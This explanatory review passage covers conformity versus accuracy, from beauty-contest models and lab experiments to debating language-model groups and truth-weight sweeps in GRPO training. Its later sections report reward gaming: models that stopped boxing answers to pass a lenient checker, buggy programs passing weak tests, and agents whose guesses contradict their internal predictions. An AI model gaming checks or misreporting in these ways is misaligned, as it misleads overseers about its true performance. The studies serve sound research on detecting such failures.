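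Another response is to publish a precise signal to only a limited share of the population, an earlier proposal that Cornand and Heinemann (2015) review in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*. When both kinds of signal are equally precise and w is 0.2, informing everyone gives an error of 0.72. Informing 83% of people, the best share, lowers it slightly, to 0.69, because the signal becomes a less reliable guide to what others will do. Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, add a second period in which the remaining people learn about the signal indirectly, for example from the media. Those who see the signal first anticipate this and react to the signal more strongly, so the bank should inform fewer people to begin with.

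The whole dispute assumes that disagreement costs society nothing. If the planner counts distance from each other person, more precise public information always lowers the average loss, provided that everyone has the same wish to conform. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, shows why the proviso matters. Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann wants to match Bob. A public signal can lead Bob and Carol to follow it so closely that Bob moves away from the truth, and Ann can no longer stay close to both. This can happen only if private signals are more than about 4.2 times as precise as the public one. In networks with a small, tightly connected core and many people trying to match it, the losses of people like Ann can outweigh the core's gains. (Murayama's agents all see the public signal. Agents who see only their neighbours face a different problem.)

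### What people do in the laboratory

The equilibrium requires people to follow the chain of anticipation to its end. Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information*, tested whether they do. Participants played in pairs. Each pair had an unknown true value and a signal that both could see, and each person also had a private signal. All the signals were equally precise. The payoffs set w at five levels. The table compares the average weight participants put on the shared signal in the second half of the rounds with the equilibrium weight and the weight for someone who stops after one round of anticipation, like the investor who chose 13.75.

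| Truth weight w | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One round of anticipation | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Participants' average | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

People conformed more as the reward put less weight on truth, but the increase was much smaller than the equilibrium predicts. If everyone at w = 0.5 used the average weight of 0.56, the mean squared error would be 0.51 instead of the predicted 0.56, and disagreement would be 0.39 instead of 0.22. A designer who relied on the equilibrium formula would get a more accurate and less unified group than expected.

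Individual participants differed widely around these averages. At w = 0.5, between 26% and 40% of participants, depending on the set of sessions, weighted the two signals about equally, and only 2 to 3% used the equilibrium weight. At w = 0, where participants were paid only for matching, they were still moving towards the shared signal when the ten rounds ended.

Limited anticipation also weakens the case against public information. Cornand and Heinemann (2015) prove that if everyone stops after one round, a more precise public signal always reduces the error in Morris and Shin's model. In the worst case from the earlier table, with a public precision of 0.125, the error would be 0.94 instead of 1.33, slightly lower than with no public signal. If everyone stops after two rounds, a more precise public signal can increase the error.

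They also simulated the mix of strategies seen in the experiment and found that more precise public information still helped. But this result depended mainly on participants whose weights no amount of anticipation explains, such as those who favoured their private signal. Without those participants, more public precision did harm in some cases where w was below 0.25 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as public information.

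These results come from signals of equal precision, but the dispute is about imprecise public signals. *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2015) varied the precision of the public signal with 108 participants in groups of six. In every round, participants first estimated the true value, then made a choice and were paid for how close it was to both the truth and the group. Private signals were off by at most 10, and the public signal by at most 20, 10 or 5. The table gives the average weight on the public signal, with the theoretical weight in brackets.

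| Largest error in the public signal | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the truth | 0.36 (0.10) | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.72 (0.90) |
| Choice at w = 0.5 | 0.48 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.95) |
| Choice at w = 0.15 | 0.61 (0.41) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.98) |

Participants gave imprecise public signals too much weight and precise ones too little. They made the same mistake in the plain estimates (first row), where they had no reason to conform, so most of it comes from misjudging precision rather than from anticipating others.

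This mistake can make a poor public signal harmful even where in theory it cannot be. At w = 0.5, someone who always gave the least precise public signal the average weight of 0.48 would have a mean squared error of about 40, compared with 33 from using only the private signal. That public signal was a quarter as precise as a private one, which is above Svensson's threshold of an eighth.

Outside the laboratory, people also decide which signals to look at. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) let participants choose how to divide their attention and again found a weaker reaction to public signals than the theory predicts. They attribute this partly to participants' limited anticipation of one another and partly to their paying too little attention to the public signal.

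## Accuracy and conformity in simulated networks

In a beauty contest, everyone sees the same public signal and chooses once. People in a social network feel pressure mainly from their neighbours and revise their opinions as they hear more. Over many rounds, conformity can slow or stop a whole group's learning, because someone who repeats a popular mistake also hides evidence that others could have used later.

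### When listeners discount what others say

Mohseni and Williams model a community trying to work out, for example, which of two candidates is better qualified. In each round, one randomly chosen agent receives a piece of private evidence and makes a public statement. Everyone hears the statement, but the speaker wants to agree only with its own neighbours, so the network determines who puts pressure on whom. Each agent has its own truth weight w, which nobody else knows.

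Let P be the probability that the speaker gives to a claim, and let N be the share of its neighbours who currently endorse that claim. The speaker endorses it if

w(2P − 1) + (1 − w)(2N − 1) > 0

If no neighbour endorses the claim, the truth weight w has to be above 1/(2P). This is the same as the critical weight against fixed peers when the lead in agreement is 1. A speaker who is 80% sure (P = 0.8) needs a truth weight above 0.625. If the neighbours split evenly, agreement favours neither answer, and the speaker says what it believes at any truth weight above 0.

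Listeners know how speakers decide, and they use Bayes' rule to work out what a statement reveals. The table uses the evidence distributions from Mohseni and Williams's simulations. It assumes that truth weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the public starts with a belief of 0.50 in the true claim.

| Speaker's neighbours | Public belief if the speaker endorses the truth | Average public belief after the speaker's statement |
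|---|---|---|
| All endorse the false claim | 0.81 | 0.536 |
| Evenly split | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| All endorse the true claim | 0.56 | 0.536 |

A lone dissenter moves opinion the most, because only someone with strong evidence and a high truth weight would accept the social penalty. But a speaker whose neighbours all endorse the false claim contradicts them only 25% of the time, so on average listeners learn most from speakers with divided neighbours, who are free to be honest.

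The best network is therefore one in which many agents have divided neighbours. In a star, every agent except the central one has only one neighbour, so there is no group to be divided. In a circle, each agent has two neighbours, and in a complete network, all agents are neighbours. The next table extends the example to large networks and again shows the average public belief in the truth after one more statement.

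| Network | One agent in ten dissents | Opinion is evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Circle | 0.552 | 0.580 |
| Complete | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Without conformity, every entry would be 0.625. The complete network does best when opinion is evenly divided, since everyone then sees an even split. The circle does best near consensus, because one dissenter frees both its neighbours from pressure to conform. In simulations with up to 20 agents and 100 rounds, the circle produced the most accurate beliefs and statements overall, and the star the least.

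These differences affect only how fast the community learns. Mohseni and Williams prove that beliefs and statements both converge on the truth with probability 1, whatever the network's shape. They assume that evidence can be strong enough to overcome any doubt short of certainty, and that some agents have truth weights arbitrarily close to 1. Under these assumptions, even if everyone endorses the false claim, someone will eventually dissent, and listeners will take the dissent seriously.

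### When conformity stops the evidence

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, find that conformity can keep a group wrong permanently. Their agents choose between two actions, like doctors choosing between treatments. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B slightly more often, 55% in the main results. In each round, an agent tries its chosen action several times, sees its own results and those of its neighbours, and updates its beliefs. If a neighbours took action A in the last round and b took action B, an agent values the two actions at

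- action A: expected success of A + k(a − b)
- action B: expected success of B + k(b − a)

Here k is a bonus coefficient, and the agreement term is a count of neighbours, so it grows with the number an agent has. Suppose an agent knows both success rates exactly. With k = 0.0005 and nine neighbours who all choose A, action A is worth about 0.505 and action B about 0.546, so the agent chooses B. With k = 0.1, a single neighbour choosing A is enough to make the agent switch to A, which is then worth 0.60, while B is worth only 0.45.

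A high truth weight offers little protection against conformity when the truth term barely distinguishes the better action from the worse one. Converting k = 0.1 in the usual way gives a truth weight of 0.91, but the better action improves the truth term by only 0.05, while switching away from one neighbour lowers the conformity payoff by 0.2.

In simulations on random networks of ten agents, everyone ended up taking the better action 96% of the time with k = 0.0005 but only 55% of the time, close to chance, with k = 0.1. Weatherall and O'Connor confirmed that conformity pushes groups toward chance by adding more actions, only one of which was better than the rest. With k = 0.5, groups found the best of three actions 34% of the time, the best of four 25% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Groups with no conformity still found the best of five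 more than 88% of the time.

Some agents in these groups know which action is better but take the worse one to conform. Weatherall and O'Connor compare them to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew that variolation protected people from smallpox but hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues. When an agent conforms in this way, its neighbours don't see the results that might have persuaded them.

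The shape of the network also affects accuracy. With k = 0.1, groups arranged in a circle settled on the better action 87% of the time. Adding a central agent connected to all the others, to form a wheel, lowered this to 57%. The central agent has the most influence but is also under the most pressure to conform. When two tightly connected groups shared a single link and k was large enough, 25 to 50% of runs ended with the agents permanently split between the two actions. The agent at the link can see that B works better for the other group but keeps choosing A with its own.

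### Why only one of the models always reaches the truth

Weatherall and O'Connor attribute the disagreement about the long run to different structural assumptions and to their own agents being less rational. The most important difference is probably where the evidence comes from. Agents in Mohseni and Williams's model keep receiving evidence whatever they say in public, but in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, agents get new evidence about action B only when somebody tries it, so once everyone has settled on A, the evidence that could correct them stops arriving.

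All the agents in this model share the same k, so none is immune to the pressure to conform. To test how much this matters, Weatherall and O'Connor let agents sometimes ignore their neighbours and act on belief alone. Rare exceptions changed little, but frequent ones made groups more accurate. In complete networks, a strong wish to conform combined with such exceptions could even help, because it stopped the group from settling on one action too early.

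Conformity can also help when people have no better way to share what they know. In an earlier model by Zollman, each agent receives one private signal, states an opinion, and then adopts the majority view among its neighbours. Conforming pools the signals, much as voting does in Condorcet's jury theorem. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, agents see their neighbours' actual results, so conformity adds little.

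### Agents that learn how to respond

Both of these models fix in advance how agents combine evidence with social pressure. Seier and colleagues instead let agents learn a strategy by reinforcement learning, and they varied the truth weight w across its whole range. Theirs is therefore the most direct test of how accuracy in a network depends on w.

Each episode has a hidden true value, 0 or 1, and lasts 20 steps. At every step, an agent sees its neighbours' latest guesses and then guesses 0 or 1, or waits. Some agents also have a noisy private signal that is correct about 62% of the time. The reward is the blend of truth and agreement described earlier. The truth part is 0.1 for a right guess and −0.2 for a wrong one, the agreement part is 0.1 for a match and −0.2 for a mismatch, and both are 0 for waiting.

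Agents rewarded mostly for agreement can score well by all giving the same fixed answer. In a test on one network, a fairly conformist population learned to answer 0 in every episode, which gives perfect agreement and 50% accuracy. The language model did the same when it answered 0 to every science question. To prevent this, Seier and colleagues randomly swap the labels 0 and 1 for each agent in each episode, so the agents can agree only by responding to one another.

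They trained populations on three networks. One links 1,000 users from the machine-learning community on the social media site Bluesky by their likes. Another links 475 members of the US Congress by their interactions on Twitter. The smallest has 37 members of the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, and links two people whenever they come within two metres of each other, so its links keep changing. They varied the truth weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They trained each population with ten random seeds and dropped one because its agents learned to wait forever at several weights.

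| Network | Agents | Agents with a private signal | Accuracy if one agent could pool every signal | Sharp change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 1,000 | 140 | over 99.9% | near w = 0.3 |
| Congress | 475 | 38 | 96.5% | near w = 0.45 |
| Hadza | 37 | 37 | 96.3% | none reported |

Below these weights, both social media populations were less accurate than the Hadza one, even though the Bluesky population had almost four times as many private signals. Accuracy in a beauty contest falls smoothly because people can move slightly towards the crowd, but these agents have only three choices.

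The payoffs may explain why the change comes below one half. Suppose an agent is certain of the truth and all its neighbours keep making the same wrong guess. Telling the truth earns 0.1w − 0.2(1 − w), repeating the mistake earns 0.1(1 − w) − 0.2w, and waiting earns 0. The agent does best by telling the truth if w is above 2/3, by waiting if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and by repeating the mistake if w is below 1/3. An agent that is only 75% sure repeats the mistake if w is below 0.44. The measured changes are near these values, but this calculation ignores future rewards and disagreement among neighbours, so the match may be partly luck.

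Seier and colleagues suggest a further reason. Most agents in the two large networks have no private signal. When w is high they wait for news, but when it is below about 0.5 more of them guess immediately, and their guesses may outweigh the informed ones.

The main text attributes the lower accuracy of the social media networks to both their size and their shape. The evidence for shape is stronger, since the 37-agent Hadza network gave more correct guesses than a 37-agent Bluesky network at every truth weight. The evidence on size mostly contradicts the claim. A 1,000-agent network built to resemble the Hadza one was more accurate than the original. The 1,000-agent Bluesky network was also more accurate than its 37-agent version at truth weights above 0.3, and did slightly worse only when agents were highly conformist. However, the larger Bluesky population had more signals in total but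 far fewer per agent, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### How some conformity helped the Hadza network

In the Hadza network, populations rewarded partly for conformity made more correct guesses in the middle of an episode than populations rewarded only for correctness. The advantage grew when agents met less often.

Conformity's advantage comes from the penalty for wrong guesses. An agent rewarded only for being correct should wait until it is two-thirds sure, and its private signal alone would make it that sure only about a quarter of the time. A reward for matching neighbours gives less certain agents a reason to guess. The advantage disappears if accuracy is measured only among agents that guessed, so conformity made agents answer more often but not more reliably. This helps if a group needs everyone to act, but not if silence is harmless.

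A milder penalty made the small Hadza population more accurate because more of its agents spoke up, but it made the large social media populations less accurate because uninformed agents added noise. With very large penalties, every population waited forever.

### Agents that say the opposite of what they believe

Seier and colleagues trained an extra output to predict the true value from each agent's internal state, and counted an agent as lying if it guessed the opposite of this prediction. Lying was rare when w was above 0.5 and became more common as w fell, especially in the social media networks. In one Congress episode at w = 0.2, chosen as a striking example, most agents in one cluster guessed wrong even though the right value could be predicted from their internal states. No agent was trying to spread misinformation, and all had the same incentives.

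How far this applies to people depends on how much weight they place on truth. Seier and colleagues estimated this weight by comparing how simulated agents learned to distribute attention among their neighbours with how Bluesky users distribute their likes. The best match was at w = 0.2, below the weight at which accuracy changes sharply. They conclude that habits of conformity that worked in small hunter-gatherer groups may suit social media poorly.

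The estimate of 0.2 is weak evidence for this. It comes from patterns of attention, not from what users said or believed. Simple formulas based only on who is connected to whom matched the data about as well. The model also fitted the Congress network poorly. Seier and colleagues attribute this to politicians having other motives, such as influence. They did not estimate a truth weight for the Hadza.

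They also note that the model leaves out recommendation algorithms, limits on human attention and differences in what agents want. The trained populations are also not at a Nash equilibrium, since a single agent retrained against the others could raise its reward by up to 20% at high truth weights. The sharp changes therefore describe what these agents learned, and a different training method might change where they occur.

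### Tipping points in groups of language models

Groups of language models can also settle on wrong answers, although nobody has set a truth weight for them. Whatever pull they feel towards agreement comes from their earlier training. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried to predict when this happens by studying one agent at a time. (The α in that paper controls how many messages an agent reads and is not a truth weight.)

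Each group had 32 copies of a model, which exchanged messages about a climate claim for eight rounds and judged it true or false. Fukushima assigned the starting opinions and so controlled what share of agents began with the correct answer. Earlier tests on single agents had shown that each message shifts the odds of an answer, and that this effect shrinks as the agent's inbox fills up. The claim's wording also tilts the agent toward one answer before it reads any messages.

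For Llama 3.1 8B, the preregistered prediction from these measurements was that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. This prediction failed badly. Even when three-quarters of the agents started out correct, the correct side won only 28 to 45% of the time, depending on how many messages the agents read.

The estimate of the lean was wrong because Fukushima had made it from one set of claims and tested the groups on another. The four test claims were false, so the correct answer was to deny them, but this model tended to affirm whatever a claim asserted. When Fukushima rewrote the claims to say the opposite, which made affirming them correct, an average of 98 to 100% of agents were correct at the end, compared with 0 to 43% for the original claims.

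Qwen3 8B behaved more as the theory predicts. For many claims it had a tipping point, a starting share of correct agents above which the group usually ended up right and below which it usually ended up wrong. Measurements on single agents predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions, and the predicted tipping points were off by 0.04 on average. Fukushima computed these predictions after the group runs but didn't use the results of those runs.

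This kind of tipping point is the same quantity as the threshold in the earlier example of blended rewards, which was the share of copies that must already be right. For one claim it was between 0.14 and 0.21, roughly what a truth weight of 0.4 would produce in that example. For another it was about 0.70. No truth weight in the example gives a threshold above one half, so something besides agreement must have been pulling the group towards the wrong answer. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed no detectable bias towards affirming claims, but Fukushima tested it only on its own, not in a group.

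### Telling models to care about being right

Telling a group of models that only correctness counts might keep agreement from misleading them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered a question, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers twice, and the majority answer counted as the group's.

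With ordinary instructions, debate often reduced accuracy. On common-sense questions, all ten combinations of models were less accurate after debating than if they had voted on their first answers. On school mathematics, six of the ten improved. Agents that changed their answers switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

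The new instructions told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for matching the true answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize its total payoff. This describes a reward with a truth weight of 1. The instructions did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these switches increased.

The prompt promised a reward but no training followed, so this result doesn't show that training with a high truth weight would fail. The experiment also can't separate a preference for agreement from too much trust in other agents. A model that aims only to be correct should still change its answer if it rates its peers as more reliable, and promising a reward doesn't make that rating more accurate.

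### Debate compared with working alone

Testing whether the exchange of answers is itself the problem requires agents that get the same chance to revise without seeing peers' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds. Depending on the condition, the agents saw their peers' solutions, solutions to unrelated problems, or only their own previous answer. The table gives the accuracy of the group's vote on difficult mathematics and science questions.

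| Model and test | Peers' solutions | Unrelated solutions | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

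Groups whose agents worked alone beat debating groups in every comparison, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen did better on both tests after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading its peers' attempts at the problem it was solving.

The agents moved strongly towards the majority. On science and logic, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That answer was often right, so the rate alone doesn't show harm. On mathematics, Qwen agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers after seeing their peers' and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones. In the last round, the average Qwen agent was right slightly more often after debate (56.1%) than after working alone (54.0%), but the group's vote was right less often (58.8% against 61.0%). This is probably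 because debate made the agents' answers more alike. On average, 83.5% of them gave the group's most common answer, compared with 73.0% when they worked alone, so fewer errors were scattered across different answers and cancelled out in the vote.

The most dramatic result was in mathematics, where at least one Ministral agent had the right answer 53.0% of the time but the group's vote was right only 20.7% of the time, a gap of 32.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited mathematics answers to 350 tokens. They raised the limit for the science questions after finding that reading peers' work made Ministral write longer answers, which the shorter limit cut off. Some of this gap may therefore come from unfinished answers rather than conformity.

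They also varied how many peers each Qwen agent could see. In Mohseni and Williams's model, having fewer neighbours protects honest disagreement when a group is close to consensus, but here it helped only a little. On mathematics, agents adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time when they saw two peers and 73.4% of the time when they saw all nine. The vote after debate never beat the vote after working alone, however many peers the agents saw. Identical models tend to make the same mistakes, so even two peers may often share the majority's error.

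## How to run a weight sweep and locate the drop in accuracy

The critical weight depends on quantities that a designer rarely knows in advance, such as how much more agreement each popular mistake gets than the correct answer. In a weight sweep, the designer locates the drop in accuracy by training otherwise identical agents at several truth weights and measuring the accuracy and agreement of each. Chance differences between training runs are the main reason a careless sweep can show a false drop or miss a real one.

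### Before the first run

The correctness and agreement terms need a common scale, or the chosen weight will be a poor guide to their relative influence. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* scores both correctness and consistency as +1 or −1, which helps, but terms with the same range can still vary by different amounts. A trainer can sample groups of answers from the starting model, measure each term's typical standard deviation within a group, and divide the term by that number throughout the sweep. The divisor should not be recomputed for each question, because that would change the balance between the terms from one question to the next. Under GRPO, comparing the advantages with and without the agreement term shows whether the chosen weight takes effect.

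Accuracy should be measured on questions kept out of training, against an answer key that the reward never used. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, show how accuracy can otherwise be overstated. Their default checker looked for a boxed answer but accepted the last number in the response if there was no box. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers. In two of three runs that also had a reward for length, accuracy stayed high under this checker but was only 16.5% and 7.7% under a strict one. Training with the strict checker removed the problem without lowering accuracy.

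The designer also has to decide what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a checker error. A sweep with that aim needs someone to read the solutions.

Average accuracy can hide a problem on one type of question, so it is best to plot a separate curve for each type. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested models trained to write programs, using a weak set of tests as the checker. Average performance on held-out tests stayed within the margin set beforehand, but close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

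The learning rate can also affect accuracy. When Singh and colleagues doubled it while training on correctness alone, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for one small model and fell by 3.2 points for another. Tuning the learning rate only at w = 1 would give that end of the sweep an unfair advantage.

### A coarse grid, then a finer one

The sweep should include both ends of the scale. The run at w = 1 rewards only correctness, so it is the baseline for measuring any loss in accuracy. The run at w = 0 uses no true labels and shows what happens when only agreement is rewarded. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also uses label-free runs to compare starting models. It finds that the number of steps a model trains before it collapses predicts how much the model would gain from training on true labels.

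Under GRPO, the grid should also include a weight such as 0.99, because even a tiny agreement bonus can make accuracy fall sharply.

Suppose a designer starts with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.99 and 1, and trains three runs at each, 21 in all. Accuracy falls by 30 points between 0.4 and 0.2. The designer then adds eight runs each at 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, and five more at w = 1, which brings the total to 50. A full grid in steps of 0.05 with eight runs at each weight would take 168. Seier and colleagues could run a grid that fine, with ten seeds, because their largest population trained in 35 minutes.

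The designer should then plot accuracy and agreement against w, and also against each other. On the second graph, a run that has lower accuracy than another run and no higher agreement suggests a training trap.

### Two definitions of the drop

The designer can define the drop by a tolerance or by a fitted change point. For the tolerance, the designer finds the lowest truth weight at which accuracy, there and at every higher weight, is within, say, 2 points of its value at w = 1. The drop begins below that weight. For the change point, the designer splits the weights at each gap between neighbours, averages the accuracies on each side, and adds up the squared differences between each accuracy and its side's average. The change point is the gap with the smallest total.

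The following table is an invented example.

| Truth weight w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 41 | 42 | 45 | 73 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 79 | 80 |
| Agreement (%) | 99 | 98 | 96 | 77 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 66 | 62 |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the lowest acceptable weight is 0.8. The change point is between 0.2 and 0.3, where splitting the sweep gives a total squared error of 42, compared with 716 for the next-best split. The two methods give different weights because accuracy declines slowly at first as the weight is lowered, then drops sharply. With a tolerance of 7 points, the lowest acceptable weight would be 0.3, just above the change point.

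A designer who wants agreement only as a proxy for truth should use the tolerance, because even the slow decline in accuracy is a loss. A designer who values agreement for its own sake might accept w = 0.4, which loses 5 points of accuracy and gains 12 points of agreement, but would want to keep w well away from the change point, where accuracy collapses.

The fitting procedure always returns a change point, even if accuracy falls in a straight line. The designer should check that a step fits clearly better than a line, then repeat the fit on random resamples of the runs to see how much the change point moves.

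### How many seeds each weight needs

Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds end at different accuracies. If the standard deviation between seeds is s and each weight has n seeds, the standard error of the difference between two weights is

s · √(2/n)

Suppose the standard deviation across seeds, s, is 2 points, and accuracy is 3 points lower at w = 0.4 than at w = 1. With three seeds per weight, the standard error of the difference is 1.63 points, so the drop is 1.8 standard errors. With eight seeds, the standard error is 1 point and the drop is 3 standard errors. A t-test at the 5% level requires about 2.8 standard errors with three seeds per weight and 2.1 with eight, so only the larger sweep would detect the drop.

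To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ, the designer needs roughly

n = 15.7 · (s/Δ)²

seeds per weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning with a spread of 5 points between seeds. A 5-point difference then needs 16 seeds per setting, a 3-point difference needs 44, and a 2-point difference needs about 99. With a spread of 2 points, the same formula gives 4 seeds or fewer for a 5-point difference, 7 for 3 points and 16 for 2 points. It slightly underestimates small numbers of seeds, so eight is a sensible minimum for a 3-point drop.

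The spread has to be estimated from separate training runs, because testing the same trained model more often reduces only the measurement error. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in simulated grid worlds, where most of the variation was between training runs. Evaluating each run three times reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36. Recording only whether each run learned the task would have needed 369 seeds to detect a 5-point difference in the success rate. A sweep should therefore keep each run's accuracy instead of labelling the run "collapsed" or "fine".

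A few seeds may also give a poor estimate of the spread, and *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that they can understate it. Its average confidence interval more than halved between two seeds and three, and nearly halved again by five. Three seeds were still not enough to rank the methods reliably.

The tolerance definition needs a stricter test, because failing to detect a loss doesn't show that the loss is small. The usual test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the tolerance. With a spread of 2 points and no measured loss, the interval is about ±3.5 points for three seeds per weight and ±1.8 for eight, so three seeds are too few to confirm a 2-point tolerance.

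Using the same seeds at every weight can make comparisons less noisy, because runs that see the same questions in the same order may share some random variation. The designer then analyses the difference between weights for each seed, as Singh and colleagues did. Pairing runs this way doesn't always reduce the noise, though. In the three pairs of runs that Son and colleagues trained with and without an agreement bonus, the differences had a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, compared with about 2.8 expected from unrelated runs with the same spread.

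### Published sweeps with one run per weight

Son and colleagues ran one seed per weight in their sweep, and accuracy varied by only 3.8 points across the four blended weights. Their repeated runs had a spread of about 2 points. At that spread, the best and worst of four runs at the same weight would differ by about 4.1 points on average, so the sweep does not show where accuracy peaks or begins to fall.

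The sweep in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* has a similar limit. The paper adds a consistency reward to ordinary GRPO, given when the model makes the same choice after the options are reordered. On MT-Bench, where a model judges which of two answers is better, this reward raised the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 80.6% to 83.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.2%.

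The full method also puts all orderings of a question into one GRPO group. The table shows the method's average results over seven benchmarks. It also converts the method's λ to a truth weight, without counting the small rewards for length and format.

| λ | Truth weight | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 68.7% | 78.3% |
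| 2 | 0.33 | 67.9% | 77.7% |

Accuracy is higher at all three blended weights than with no consistency reward, so the sweep found no drop at weights as low as w = 0.33. It didn't include lower weights, where a drop is more likely in theory. The published scores also don't include the spread between seeds, so the differences of about a point between the blended weights may be due to chance.

The grouping also seems to matter. At λ = 1, when all orderings shared a group, the consistency reward raised average consistency by 2.1 points and average accuracy by 2.0 points. When each ordering had its own group, average consistency rose by only 1.1 points and average accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

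### A helpful reward that hurt at high weight

Singh and colleagues ran a sweep with many more seeds. Their extra term was a "dense" reward, which gives separate credit to different parts of a solution, rather than peer agreement. They cut each solution into six segments and sampled four continuations from each cut. A segment earned credit if it raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The sweep therefore tests whether a side reward based on correctness can still do harm.

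Before training, the reward looked excellent. The part of its update that reweighting whole solutions could not produce had an average cosine of 0.84 with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B was then trained on mathematics problems for 32 steps, with the dense credit added using a coefficient α. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with rewarding only the final answer. The second column converts α to the share of weight on the final answer.

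| α | Weight on final answer | Seeds | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 14 | −0.5 | −2.6 to +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 14 | −0.4 | −2.3 to +1.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 14 | −0.3 | −1.8 to +1.2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 6 | −6.5 | −10.1 to −1.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6 | −6.4 | −10.7 to +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 6 | −10.5 | −14.4 to −6.1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 8 | −12.4 | −16.1 to −8.7 |

The two definitions agree here. With a tolerance of 3 points, the highest acceptable α is 1, and the fitted change point is between 1 and 2. The location is not certain, because after correcting for the number of comparisons, the loss at α = 5 is statistically significant but the losses at α = 2 and 3 are not.

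In runs with α = 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the reward still pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine to the reference above 0.96. The model's outputs became more random and moved much further from those of the original model, which Singh and colleagues see as a sign of over-optimization. An agreement term that tracks correctness well at the start could plausibly fail in the same way, so a good initial correlation doesn't make every weight safe.

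The scaling rule may also affect the size of the accuracy loss. At α = 3, the loss was 6.4 points under the rule used for most of the table and 14.0 points when the trainer standardized the two terms separately, but each group had only five or six seeds, and their intervals overlap. The run at α = 5 used separate standardization, so part of its larger loss may come from the change of rule.

A sweep on the larger Qwen2.5-7B was much less orderly. Accuracy fell by an average of 22 points at α = 5 and 27 at α = 8, but only 5 at α = 12. Three of the five seeds collapsed at α = 5 and three at α = 8, but none did at α = 12. With only three seeds, accuracy at α = 5 had risen on average during training, but adding two more seeds turned that gain into a loss. A change point fitted to these averages would therefore mean very little.

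### What moves the drop

For copies of one model choosing between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, the earlier formulas can be solved for the truth weight. Let p be the share of answers that are right at the start, K the GRPO group size and J the quality of the checker, which is 1 minus its two error rates. Training favours the right answer if

w > h / (J + h), where h = (1 − 2p)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

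This assumes that agreement is the share of matching samples and that the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the weight at which accuracy drops.

| Starting accuracy | Groups of 4, perfect checker | Groups of 8, perfect checker | Groups of 64, perfect checker | Groups of 8, J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
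| 30% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
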